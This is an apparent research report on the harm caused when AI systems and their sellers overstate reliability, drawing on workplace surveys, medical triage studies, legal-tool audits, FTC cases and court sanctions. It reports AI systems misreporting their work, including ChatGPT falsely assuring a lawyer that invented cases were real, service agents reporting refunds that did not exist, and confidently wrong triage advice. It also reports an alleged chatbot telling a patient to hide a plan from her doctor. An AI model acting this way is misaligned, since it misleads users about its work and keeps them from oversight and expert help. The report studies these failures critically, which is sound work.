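The Work AI Institute, which produced the report, belongs to Glean, a company that sells software for connecting AI to an employer's data. The largest item in the table is the time people spend giving AI information it lacks, the problem Glean's product is meant to solve. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) announces the findings and ends with a description of that product. Outside academics co-wrote the report, but the choice of what to count as a hidden cost still suits Glean.

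*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyses a third survey, from outside both companies. It covers 412 employees of JetBrains, which makes programming software and has a stake in the results because it sells AI coding tools. Several of the researchers work at JetBrains, and others are at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Irvine. Of the 299 employees who answered a question about colleagues' work, 55% had handled material they suspected was AI-generated, and the average time lost was 1.6 hours a week. If that average covers only the people who had handled such material, the loss is about 0.9 hours for each person who answered. Team leads were more likely than others to have handled it (73%, compared with 50%).

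Technical staff who used coding agents reported a median saving of 10 hours in the previous week. When asked what had lost them time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer described output that was wrong, looked right but wasn't, or was of low quality. One described a fix that looked plausible but was useless. Another 18% mentioned the time spent checking, which some said could exceed the time saved. But the people who complained of bad output reported the same median saving as the rest, so by their own estimates the AI was still well worth using.

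### Careless colleagues and misleading systems

The workslop survey's questions covered the work and the sender, so its results cannot show whether an AI's overclaim helped cause the time recipients lost. The sender of a bad memo may have pasted in the AI's draft without reading it, or may have asked the AI to verify every figure and been falsely assured that it had. The recipient loses the same two hours in both cases, but the overclaim contributes to the loss only in the second.

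Carelessness explains at least part of the problem. Niederhoffer and colleagues found that 53% of respondents admitted to at least sometimes sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 12% admitted passing on AI output that they believed was wrong. These senders had not been deceived about the quality of the work, so more honest AI systems would not stop them, although better systems might produce bad work less often.

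Another 41% said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked. Some may have relied on the system's account of what it had done, which would make them more likely victims of overclaiming. Surveys that rely on people admitting to such cases will undercount them, because someone who believes a false report doesn't know there is anything to admit. The report's headline figure, that 69% of AI users have sent work they could not stand behind, is less useful here because it also includes people who used tools their employer had not approved, regardless of the quality of the work.

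Warnings can also shift the work of checking onto the reader. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work onto the people who received its output. One particularly resented getting AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, and wondered why anyone should check what the sender had not bothered to proofread. Such a note is honest and makes the reader more likely to catch an error, but it doesn't indicate where the errors might be, so the reader has to check everything. A note that the sender had confirmed the figures but not the sources would leave the reader much less to check.

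### Minutes in logs and hours in surveys

| Source | What it counts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Agent activity after a disputed report | 12.7 minutes per case |
| BetterUp | Recipient's time on a piece of workslop | 1 hour 56 minutes per instance |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Time spent on colleagues' suspected AI material | 1.6 hours per week |
| Hinds and colleagues | Supervising the output of one's own AI tools | 2.2 hours per week |

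The times in the surveys are much longer than those in the logs, partly because the two measure different things. The log figure covers one dispute about one claim and leaves out the user's own time. Workslop may need a complete rewrite, and the recipient often lacks the background to do it quickly. The weekly figures add up many small tasks. People also remember annoying work better than routine work, which probably inflates all three survey estimates.

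About ten disputes of average length would fill the 2.2 hours a week that people report spending on supervision. A programmer who received 28 work reports a week and caught every false one would have that many disputes. But programmers in the logs objected to a false report only once in every five or six sessions, so they would need nearly 60 sessions to reach ten. The comparison is rough, because most of the people Hinds and colleagues surveyed are not programmers. Still, it suggests that people spend a small part of their supervision time arguing with AI systems about false reports, and most of it checking work that may turn out to be fine. They do that checking partly because the reports are unreliable.

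## Evidence on delay in turning to an expert

Time lost to an AI system's false report does more harm when the problem gets worse in the meantime. A stroke, a tax demand and a leaking pipe are easier to deal with early. A user who gets a confident answer may stop looking for help, believing that the problem is solved or harmless. If the answer doesn't work, the system may suggest something else, and repeated attempts can use up the time in which an expert could have helped. Some systems, such as a company's customer-service agent, also control access to the expert and may fail to pass on cases they can't handle.

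Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on what the waiting costs. Suppose an expert charges *E*, another try with the AI costs *a*, and the delay does further damage *w*. If the try succeeds with probability *q*, and the user otherwise goes to the expert, the average cost is *a* + *w* + (1 − *q*)*E*. That is less than *E* only if

*q* > (*a* + *w*)/*E*.

In the cost model, where the expert costs $400 and a try costs $40, another try is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10% and waiting does no damage. If each try allows $200 of further damage, the chance has to be above 60%. A user who is told the chance is 90% when it is really 40% will try again and lose $80 on average. Three failures in a row cost $720 before the expert starts. The loss would be smaller if the system lowered its forecast after each failure, but in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, GPT-4.1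 hardly lowered its forecasts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that lacks a piece of information and has nothing else left to do. The agent should count its failed searches and use two thresholds to decide whether to search again or ask a person.

### What people decided with a chatbot's help

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is the best test of whether chatbots help the public choose the right care. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care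 for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

Participants who used a chatbot chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

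The chatbots did much better without the participants:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right care, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Some of the chatbots' knowledge went unused because participants left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. More knowledge was lost because participants couldn't reliably recognize correct suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants described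 a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

All the groups, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent their cases were. Users of GPT-4o tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, though Bean and colleagues do not treat the difference as significant. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that chatbots delay care compared with what people ordinarily do. However, the participants were not ill, and the models are now more than two years old.

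In the study, the models mostly passed when given medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients didn't predict the participants' results well either, since they chose the right care 57.3% of the time. A seller can therefore quote an exam score truthfully and still leave buyers expecting far too much.

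### Whether chatbots send emergencies to hospital

In several tests from 2026, researchers gave chatbots written cases and scored their recommendations. No patients made decisions in these tests, so they measure bad advice but not how much delay it would cause. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* makes the same point about an earlier study of self-diagnosis, which found that only 31% of ChatGPT's answers were right but did not measure delayed treatment.

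The best known of these tests is of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance. It had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

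That 52% is based on only four cases, covering asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such error. It seems to have had trouble with patients who were still fairly stable but getting worse. In the asthma case, it correctly described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

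Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic versions of the same four cases through six other models. With the original prompt, which required a single letter as the answer, the models were too slow to send the patient to hospital in 17% of responses. When the models answered in ordinary prose, the rate rose to 50%. But every error in the prose answers was a recommendation to get care the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. In addition, 60% of the prose answers told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present, which a real patient could have checked and reported back. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, so the earlier result may still be right for that product, but it is a poor estimate for chatbots in general.

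Rates were lower in two larger sets of emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer versions of three chatbots in July 2026 with 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which called for emergency care.

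| Test | System | Emergencies given too slow a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, two conditions | ChatGPT Health | 52% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 0% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, letter answers | six models | 17% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, prose answers | six models | 50% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 5.5% |
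| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | 22% |

The psychiatric test is the most useful one on false assurance because the chatbots also had to rate their confidence. They rated it high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 emergencies for which they recommended too slow a response, so a user could not tell these answers from the good ones. Expressing doubt in those 23 cases would not have corrected the recommendations, but it would have given the user a reason to ring someone.

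The opposite mistake, recommending more urgent care than the case needed, was far more common. It accounted for 97.1% of the 786 wrong answers in the psychiatric test, and ChatGPT Health told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. These errors also waste time and money, but they bring people to an expert sooner. The test messages were unusually complete, with a median length of 564 words in the psychiatric test. Real users would probably leave out some of the information the chatbot needs, as people did in the Oxford conversations.

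### Cases of delayed care

A case from Switzerland shows how reassurance can keep a patient at home, and how hard it is to assign blame for the delay. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who began to see double a few days after a heart procedure. The doctor who performed it called this a harmless after-effect but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it happened again.

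When it happened again, he asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether visual disturbance was possible after such a procedure. He already suspected a stroke and hoped for an answer that would save him the trip. ChatGPT replied that it was possible, that he should inform his doctor, and that in most cases the problem would soon go away. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary loss of blood supply to the brain that can precede a full stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

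A doctor had reassured the man before ChatGPT did, and his question to ChatGPT invited a comforting answer, although the report's title blames ChatGPT. When Saenger and colleagues asked directly whether the symptoms could be a stroke, ChatGPT told them not to delay seeking care. The most misleading part of its original answer was the prediction that the problem would probably pass, because ChatGPT had almost no information about the patient. The answer also didn't warn him about strokes. If ChatGPT had said it couldn't rule out a stroke, he might have followed his doctor's instruction a day earlier, or he might still have stayed at home, given how much he wanted to.

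Two lawsuits make more serious allegations. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI says its chatbot isn't meant to replace medical professionals. *Don't Tell the Doctor* (Guetta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports a suit by the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle. They say she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medication, and that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI replied that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. Both accounts are the plaintiffs' claims. If the parents'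 account is true, ChatGPT went well beyond false reassurance, because it kept their daughter from the person most likely to stop the plan.

### Patients who would have seen no doctor

AI delays care only if the patient would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner, and many would not have seen one at all. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a survey by the American health-policy organisation KFF, found that 19% of people who used AI for health questions did so largely because they couldn't afford a professional, and 18% because they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. Even an honest chatbot's advice to see a doctor today may not change what these people do. If it doesn't, any harm from waiting is due to the price or scarcity of doctors.

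In the same poll, 42% of those who had asked about physical health and 58% of those who had asked about mental health did not follow up with a professional. Not all of them delayed care they needed, since many questions about a cold or a diet don't require a doctor.

West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring delay. The non-profit group and the pollster Gallup surveyed 5,660 American adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 14% said that what the AI told them had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. The press release projects this to about 14 million Americans. That looks too high, because the release also puts the number of adults who have used AI for health at 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million.

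Those 9 million or so are the people whom false assurance could have delayed. But the survey did not record whether the AI was right, and a person who correctly learns that a rash is harmless has saved the cost of a visit. Of recent users, 22% said that AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 46% said that it had made them more confident in talking to a provider. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of how patients use chatbots over time, describes a woman who consulted two chatbots about an ear problem. Both stressed how serious it was and told her to have the ear examined immediately, which she did. Subtracting the 14% from the 22% would not show the net effect, because one early diagnosis of cancer can matter more than thousands of skipped visits for colds. But the benefits are plausibly as common as the delays, and someone with no doctor to call gets the benefits without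 forgoing a visit.

An experiment could separate the effects. Researchers would recruit people with new symptoms and assign them at random to one of three groups:

- a chatbot in its present form
- the same chatbot with a truthful statement of how sure it is and what it can't rule out
- their usual sources, without a chatbot

Researchers would then record how many hours passed before each person contacted a professional. Afterwards, a doctor who didn't know which group each person was in would judge how soon that person had needed help. Comparing the falsely reassuring chatbot with the honest one would show how much delay false reassurance causes. Comparing the honest chatbot with people's usual sources would show whether a chatbot that doesn't overclaim leads people to seek care earlier or later. Comparing people who can afford a doctor with people who can't would show how much of the delay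 better information could remove. No ethics committee would let researchers make a chatbot falsely reassuring, but a company could add the honest wording for half its users and track both groups.

Little research examines what patients actually do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, notes that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice or seek care rely largely on what people say they intend to do. The Oxford experiment recorded people's choices, but the illnesses were imaginary.

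### Deadlines in law and tax

In law and tax, the harm from delay often comes all at once, when a deadline passes. Suppose a small firm receives a tax demand for $5,000 and has 30 days to object. An accountant would charge $600 and get the demand reduced to $1,000. The owner instead asks an AI system, which drafts a letter and states that sending it preserves the right to object. The system has not checked the rules, and the letter is not a valid objection. The owner learns this on day 40, hires the accountant anyway, and pays the full $5,000.

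The delay cost this firm $4,000. The accountant's $600 is not part of the loss, because the firm would have paid it anyway. How much of the $4,000 was due to the AI's false statement depends on what the owner would have done without it. The statement caused the whole loss if the owner would otherwise have gone to the accountant on day 5, but none of it if the owner could not have afforded the accountant and would have written an equally useless letter alone. An honest system could have drafted the same bad letter and still left the owner time to ask someone, by adding a note that it had not checked whether the letter met the requirements and that the deadline was in 30 days.

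Studies that add up what accountants or lawyers charge to correct AI-assisted work will overstate the cost of false claims about AI's capabilities unless they account for what clients would have done without AI. They can also understate it, because these bills don't include the harm to a client who has lost the right to object. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that an AI invented, but this is a different problem from delay, because the clients had already turned to an expert.

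### Agents that should hand over

In customer service, the company decides how easily a customer reaches a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes how the service agents of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, follow escalation rules with thresholds that can change when staff are short. This makes sense, because a person busy with a trivial question can't help with an urgent one. But two customers with the same problem may get different treatment depending on how busy the staff are.

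Whether the second customer suffers from an overclaim depends on what the agent tells them. If it says that no one is free for two hours, the customer still has to wait because staff are scarce, but can plan around the delay or try the telephone. If it keeps proposing fixes as though it could solve the problem, or reports a refund that doesn't exist, as some of the agents in Advani's tests did, the customer loses the same two hours and perhaps several more days. A company that tracks only how many chats end without a member of staff can't see the difference, because it counts a customer who gives up or believes a false report of a refund the same as one whose problem is solved.

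How well agents judge when to ask is easier to measure in programming. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 coding and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor-racing data without defining "quick". Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who gives the missing information if the question is relevant.

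Four leading models from early 2026 had three attempts at each task:

| | Database tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with all the information | 86% to 91% | 67% to 85% |
| Solved when the agent had to ask | 5% to 39% | 1% to 9% |
| Share of the gaps the agent asked about | 14% to 61% | 24% to 36% |

Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI report that the agents filled the gaps with confident assumptions and produced plausible but wrong results. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 rarely asked questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on the database tasks, but about two thirds of them were irrelevant.

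The solution rates understate how well the agents ask for help. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without help, and a single missed gap is enough to fail. If the chances were independent, an agent with a 61% chance of asking about each gap would ask about all four gaps in a task in only about 14% of attempts. The share of gaps covered is a fairer measure, and even the best agent missed about four in ten. The test also concerns missing information more than missing skill, so an agent that learns to ask what "quick" means may still not recognise that a problem is too hard for it.

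An agent that asks about everything hands the work back to the user. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on both the share of gaps they ask about, *R*, and the share of their questions that are relevant, *P*, combined as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that needs 50 questions to clear up four of five gaps has an *R* of 80% and a *P* of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. When they trained a smaller model with a reward based on this score, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between database work and coding, so it seems developers can at least partly train agents out of failing to ask.

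To ask for help with problems that are too hard for it, an agent also needs a fair idea of its chances of solving them. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method in which a weaker model keeps updating its estimate of success as it works and passes the task to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected value. In simulations, the method worked only when the estimates were well calibrated. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models' estimates rose even on tasks they went on to fail. An agent like this would become less likely to ask for help the longer it worked on a task it couldn't do.

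## Sellers' claims and failed work in audits, courts and regulators' cases

The experiments and surveys seldom identify who gave users a mistaken idea of an AI system. Audits and legal cases are better for this because they usually record the seller's own words, and some also state the loss in money. They are a poor guide to how often such losses occur, since a failure becomes a case only if somebody notices and pursues it.

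### An audit of legal research tools

Lawyers who do research with a general chatbot risk citing court decisions that don't exist. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, marketed their AI tools in 2023 and 2024 as a way to avoid this. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that the AI in Westlaw, the company's research service, reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The tools search a legal database, and a language model then answers from the documents they find instead of from its training data.

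Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no published evidence for these promises and tested three of the tools. They publicly registered 202 questions before the test, so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 covered law that varies between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 assumed something false. People with legal training graded every answer by hand.

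An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
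| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, so searching a database first helped. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it left most questions without a full answer. When it did answer fully, it was wrong or badly sourced almost half the time.

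LexisNexis's defence relies on a narrow definition of "hallucination". After the test it released a new version and explained that "our promise is not perfection", only that the linked citations are free of hallucinations. By this definition, a citation passes if its link opens a real document. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could then cite the same famous Supreme Court case in answer to every question and still be "hallucination-free". When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real but obscure decision by another judge. The narrow promise may be true, but a buyer who relies on the answers will be wrong about one time in six.

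The errors that remain are also harder to catch. A lawyer can detect an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument. Westlaw's tool, for instance, several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

A promise of near-zero errors can make it rational to skip that reading. Suppose, using invented figures, that checking an answer takes $100 of a lawyer's time and catches every error, and that an unnoticed error does $2,000 of harm. Checking then saves money on average whenever more than 5% of answers are wrong, so a lawyer who believes the rate is 1% will reasonably not check. If the rate is really 33%, as it was for Westlaw's tool, each unchecked answer costs $660 on average, $560 more than checking it. At Lexis+ AI's 17%, the extra cost is $240.

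Buyers could not easily find out the real rate before buying. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they published results for Ask Practical Law AI.

These rates describe products from the spring of 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave 17% to 33% as the rates at which such tools hallucinate, but the models behind them have changed several times since 2024, and the current rates are probably lower, though not zero. The court decisions discussed below include some from 2026 in which lawyers had used CoCounsel or LexisNexis products.

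### Cases of the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against a seller who makes a false claim or makes a claim without the evidence to support it. The second ground is close to the definition of an overclaim, since the FTC doesn't have to prove that the product fails. All three companies below settled, so the accounts of what they did are the FTC's allegations, not a court's findings.

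| Company | Product | Price | Payment under the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "robot lawyer" | $36 every two months, or $49.99 a month for small businesses | $193,000 |
| Air AI | automated telephone agents, coaching and resale licences | $15,000 to $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Workado | detector of AI-written text | monthly subscription | none |

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and claimed that consumers could use it to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website carried praise that seemed to come from the Los Angeles Times but came from a high-school student's piece on a page for young contributors. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, the company never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer and hired no lawyers to check its documents. A user who wanted to sue for assault typed a short phrase about the incident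 and got the same irrelevant reply to anything they added. The service then produced a half-page letter demanding money. Some subscribers complained that their documents were unfit for use.

The FTC ended the case in January 2025 with an order in which DoNotPay neither admits nor denies the charges. The $193,000 would refund about 5,400 two-month subscriptions. The company also had to write to everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may still say its service performs like a lawyer if it has good evidence.

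For some users, the subscription fee was probably the smaller loss, because a useless letter can make them miss a deadline, as in the tax example. The complaint includes no estimate of such losses. But the false claim did not harm anyone who knew that the service filled in a template and thought $36 was a fair price.

Air AI told small businesses that its "conversational AI" could hold phone calls of 10 to 40 minutes and do the whole job of a full-time sales agent without training or management. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the software often could not place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address. It also alleges that some buyers never received the software and that others had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask.

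One customer had paid for a licence to resell the technology and spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. The agent read aloud parts of its script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up replies when it had none. He gave up on the demonstration. The FTC's total of roughly $19 million covers only what customers paid, so it excludes the months he lost. The largest individual losses were $100,000 according to the complaint, but $250,000 according to the announcement (FTC, 2025).

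Only part of the $19 million is a cost of overstated AI. Air AI also promised that buyers would earn back their money within months, and guaranteed a refund if they didn't. Those promises, which a dishonest seller could make about any product, may have sold more licences than the telephone agent did. The owners rarely honoured the refund guarantee, and in August 2024 they wrote to several customers that they had no money left.

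The settlement, which became final in April 2026, returns almost nothing to customers. The judgment is for $18 million, but the FTC suspended most of it because the defendants could not pay. They must pay $50,000, or about 26 cents for every $100 that customers spent. The settlement also bans the company and its operators from selling business opportunities.

Workado claimed its detector could tell AI-written text from human writing with more than 98% accuracy. In tests cited in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the detector's underlying model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. Workado sold the detector mainly to marketers and other writers, but the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. According to the FTC, Workado had neither built nor trained the model itself.

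The order requires Workado to have evidence for future claims and to email its customers about the settlement, but not to pay anything. The people with the most to lose from a bad detector often aren't its customers and wouldn't receive a refund. The FTC gives the examples of a student wrongly accused of cheating and a journalist whose article an editor rejects. The 53% figure is for AI-written text, so it doesn't show how often the detector mislabeled human writing as AI-generated.

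The FTC has kept pursuing overclaims through a change of government. The DoNotPay case began under President Biden, and the other two under President Trump. The FTC did set aside one order, against Rytr, in December 2025, citing the new administration's AI policy. It had objected that Rytr's writing assistant could produce unlimited detailed customer reviews. That objection was to what buyers could do with a working product, so dropping it doesn't suggest more tolerance for products that fail to work as advertised. The Securities and Exchange Commission has brought similar cases, and CFO Dive mentions one from 2025 against the restaurant-technology company Presto Automation. But the commission's job is to protect investors, and money recovered for them does not help users.

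### Microsoft's productivity figures

An advertisement can report survey results accurately and still imply more than the evidence supports. Microsoft advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of users of its Copilot assistant, depending on how long they had used it, said they were more productive. In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, reviewed this and other Copilot claims. It concluded that the study showed how productive users felt and did not support a claim that they had become more productive. It recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. Microsoft disagreed but said it would comply.

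The distinction matters because the programmers in METR's first trial also felt faster with AI when they were slower. The Copilot review did not measure productivity either, so Copilot may well have helped the people who said it did. The review also did not estimate a loss, and nobody got any money back. An employer that bought thousands of licences because of the percentages might have lost a lot or nothing.

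### Air Canada's chatbot and Deloitte's report

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

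The chatbot made a plain error, but it had claimed nothing about its own abilities. If anyone overclaimed, it was Air Canada, which implied that customers could rely on the chatbot by putting it on the website without a warning. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page that the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have to check one part of the website against another, and it made the airline bear the loss. But Moffatt had to pursue the matter for over a year to recover a sum that many people would have written off.

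The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. After the report was published in 2025, the academic Chris Rudge noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government kept the report's recommendations, which the responsible department said were unaffected.

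Nothing public suggests that Deloitte received any assurance, from the model's maker or in the model's output, that the references were sound. The firm delivered unchecked work under its own name to a client that had paid for expert checking and had no warning that it hadn't been done. Taxpayers paid for the unverified work, less the refund. If the AI system had marked its references as unconfirmed, someone might have checked them, but experts charging that much should check references regardless.

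### Invented citations in court

Court cases provide by far the largest collection of failed AI work. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, broke down the 1,492 American cases in the copy of 12 October. In 885 cases the person responsible had no lawyer, and in 587 a lawyer was involved. Courts ordered payments in 158 of the lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums combine fines with the other side's legal fees. In 116 cases the lawyer received a professional sanction, and many of the rest ended with a warning.

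The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and he told Robert that better AI models and tools are largely responsible. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because he finds many decisions late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database listed 712 cases at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so he must have added over 200 of those later. A similar number of late additions would wipe out the decline between the first and third quarters. Courts also notice invented cases more easily than real ones that do not support the argument, so the remaining errors may be the ones that judges catch least.

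None of this evidence shows how often these failures occur. The Charlotin database leaves out fake citations that no court discussed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. His opinion is more credible because he sells a program that checks citations and would gain if people thought the problem was bigger.

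A fine is also a poor measure of the harm. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for filing a brief that she had drafted largely with AI and not verified, and for not being forthcoming about it afterwards. The court said it would probably have been more lenient had she been candid, as Vaquill AI notes. Part of the fine was therefore for her conduct after the error, not for any harm the false citations caused.

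A faulty brief often harms others besides the person who wrote it. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit removed a lawyer whose staff had drafted a prisoner's briefs with CoCounsel. The court also refused to pay him for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. Farris was challenging the length of his sentence, and the court put off deciding that question while it dealt with his lawyer. In New York, a judge spent publicly funded time on a lawyer's false citations and imposed sanctions that ended the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the lawyer then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

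When officials use AI, the loss falls on people who had no say in its use. The Charlotin database includes a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because it relied on invented legal authorities. In a Georgia criminal case, also in the database, invented and misrepresented citations were attributed to both the prosecutor and the judge, and the state's supreme court sent the case back to the trial court. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court publicly reprimanded a government lawyer for a brief with invented quotations. It would have imposed a harsher sanction if he had not already suffered professionally.

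### Misplaced trust and ignored warnings

Some of these lawyers could reasonably say that an AI system misled them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent case, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had given him was real. ChatGPT assured him that it was, and that the other decisions it had given him could be found in the main legal databases. Because the system overclaimed about its own work, the only check he had tried failed. The court still fined him, his colleague and their firm $5,000 because they had stood by the citations after their opponents could not find the cases.

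Few lawyers can now claim they didn't know the risks of using AI. By May 2024, according to Magesh and colleagues, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of it. Lawyers also have a duty to verify what they sign, whatever tool they use. In most of the recent cases that name a general chatbot, lawyers therefore seem to have failed to heed a warning, and a more honest chatbot would have prevented only some of these cases.

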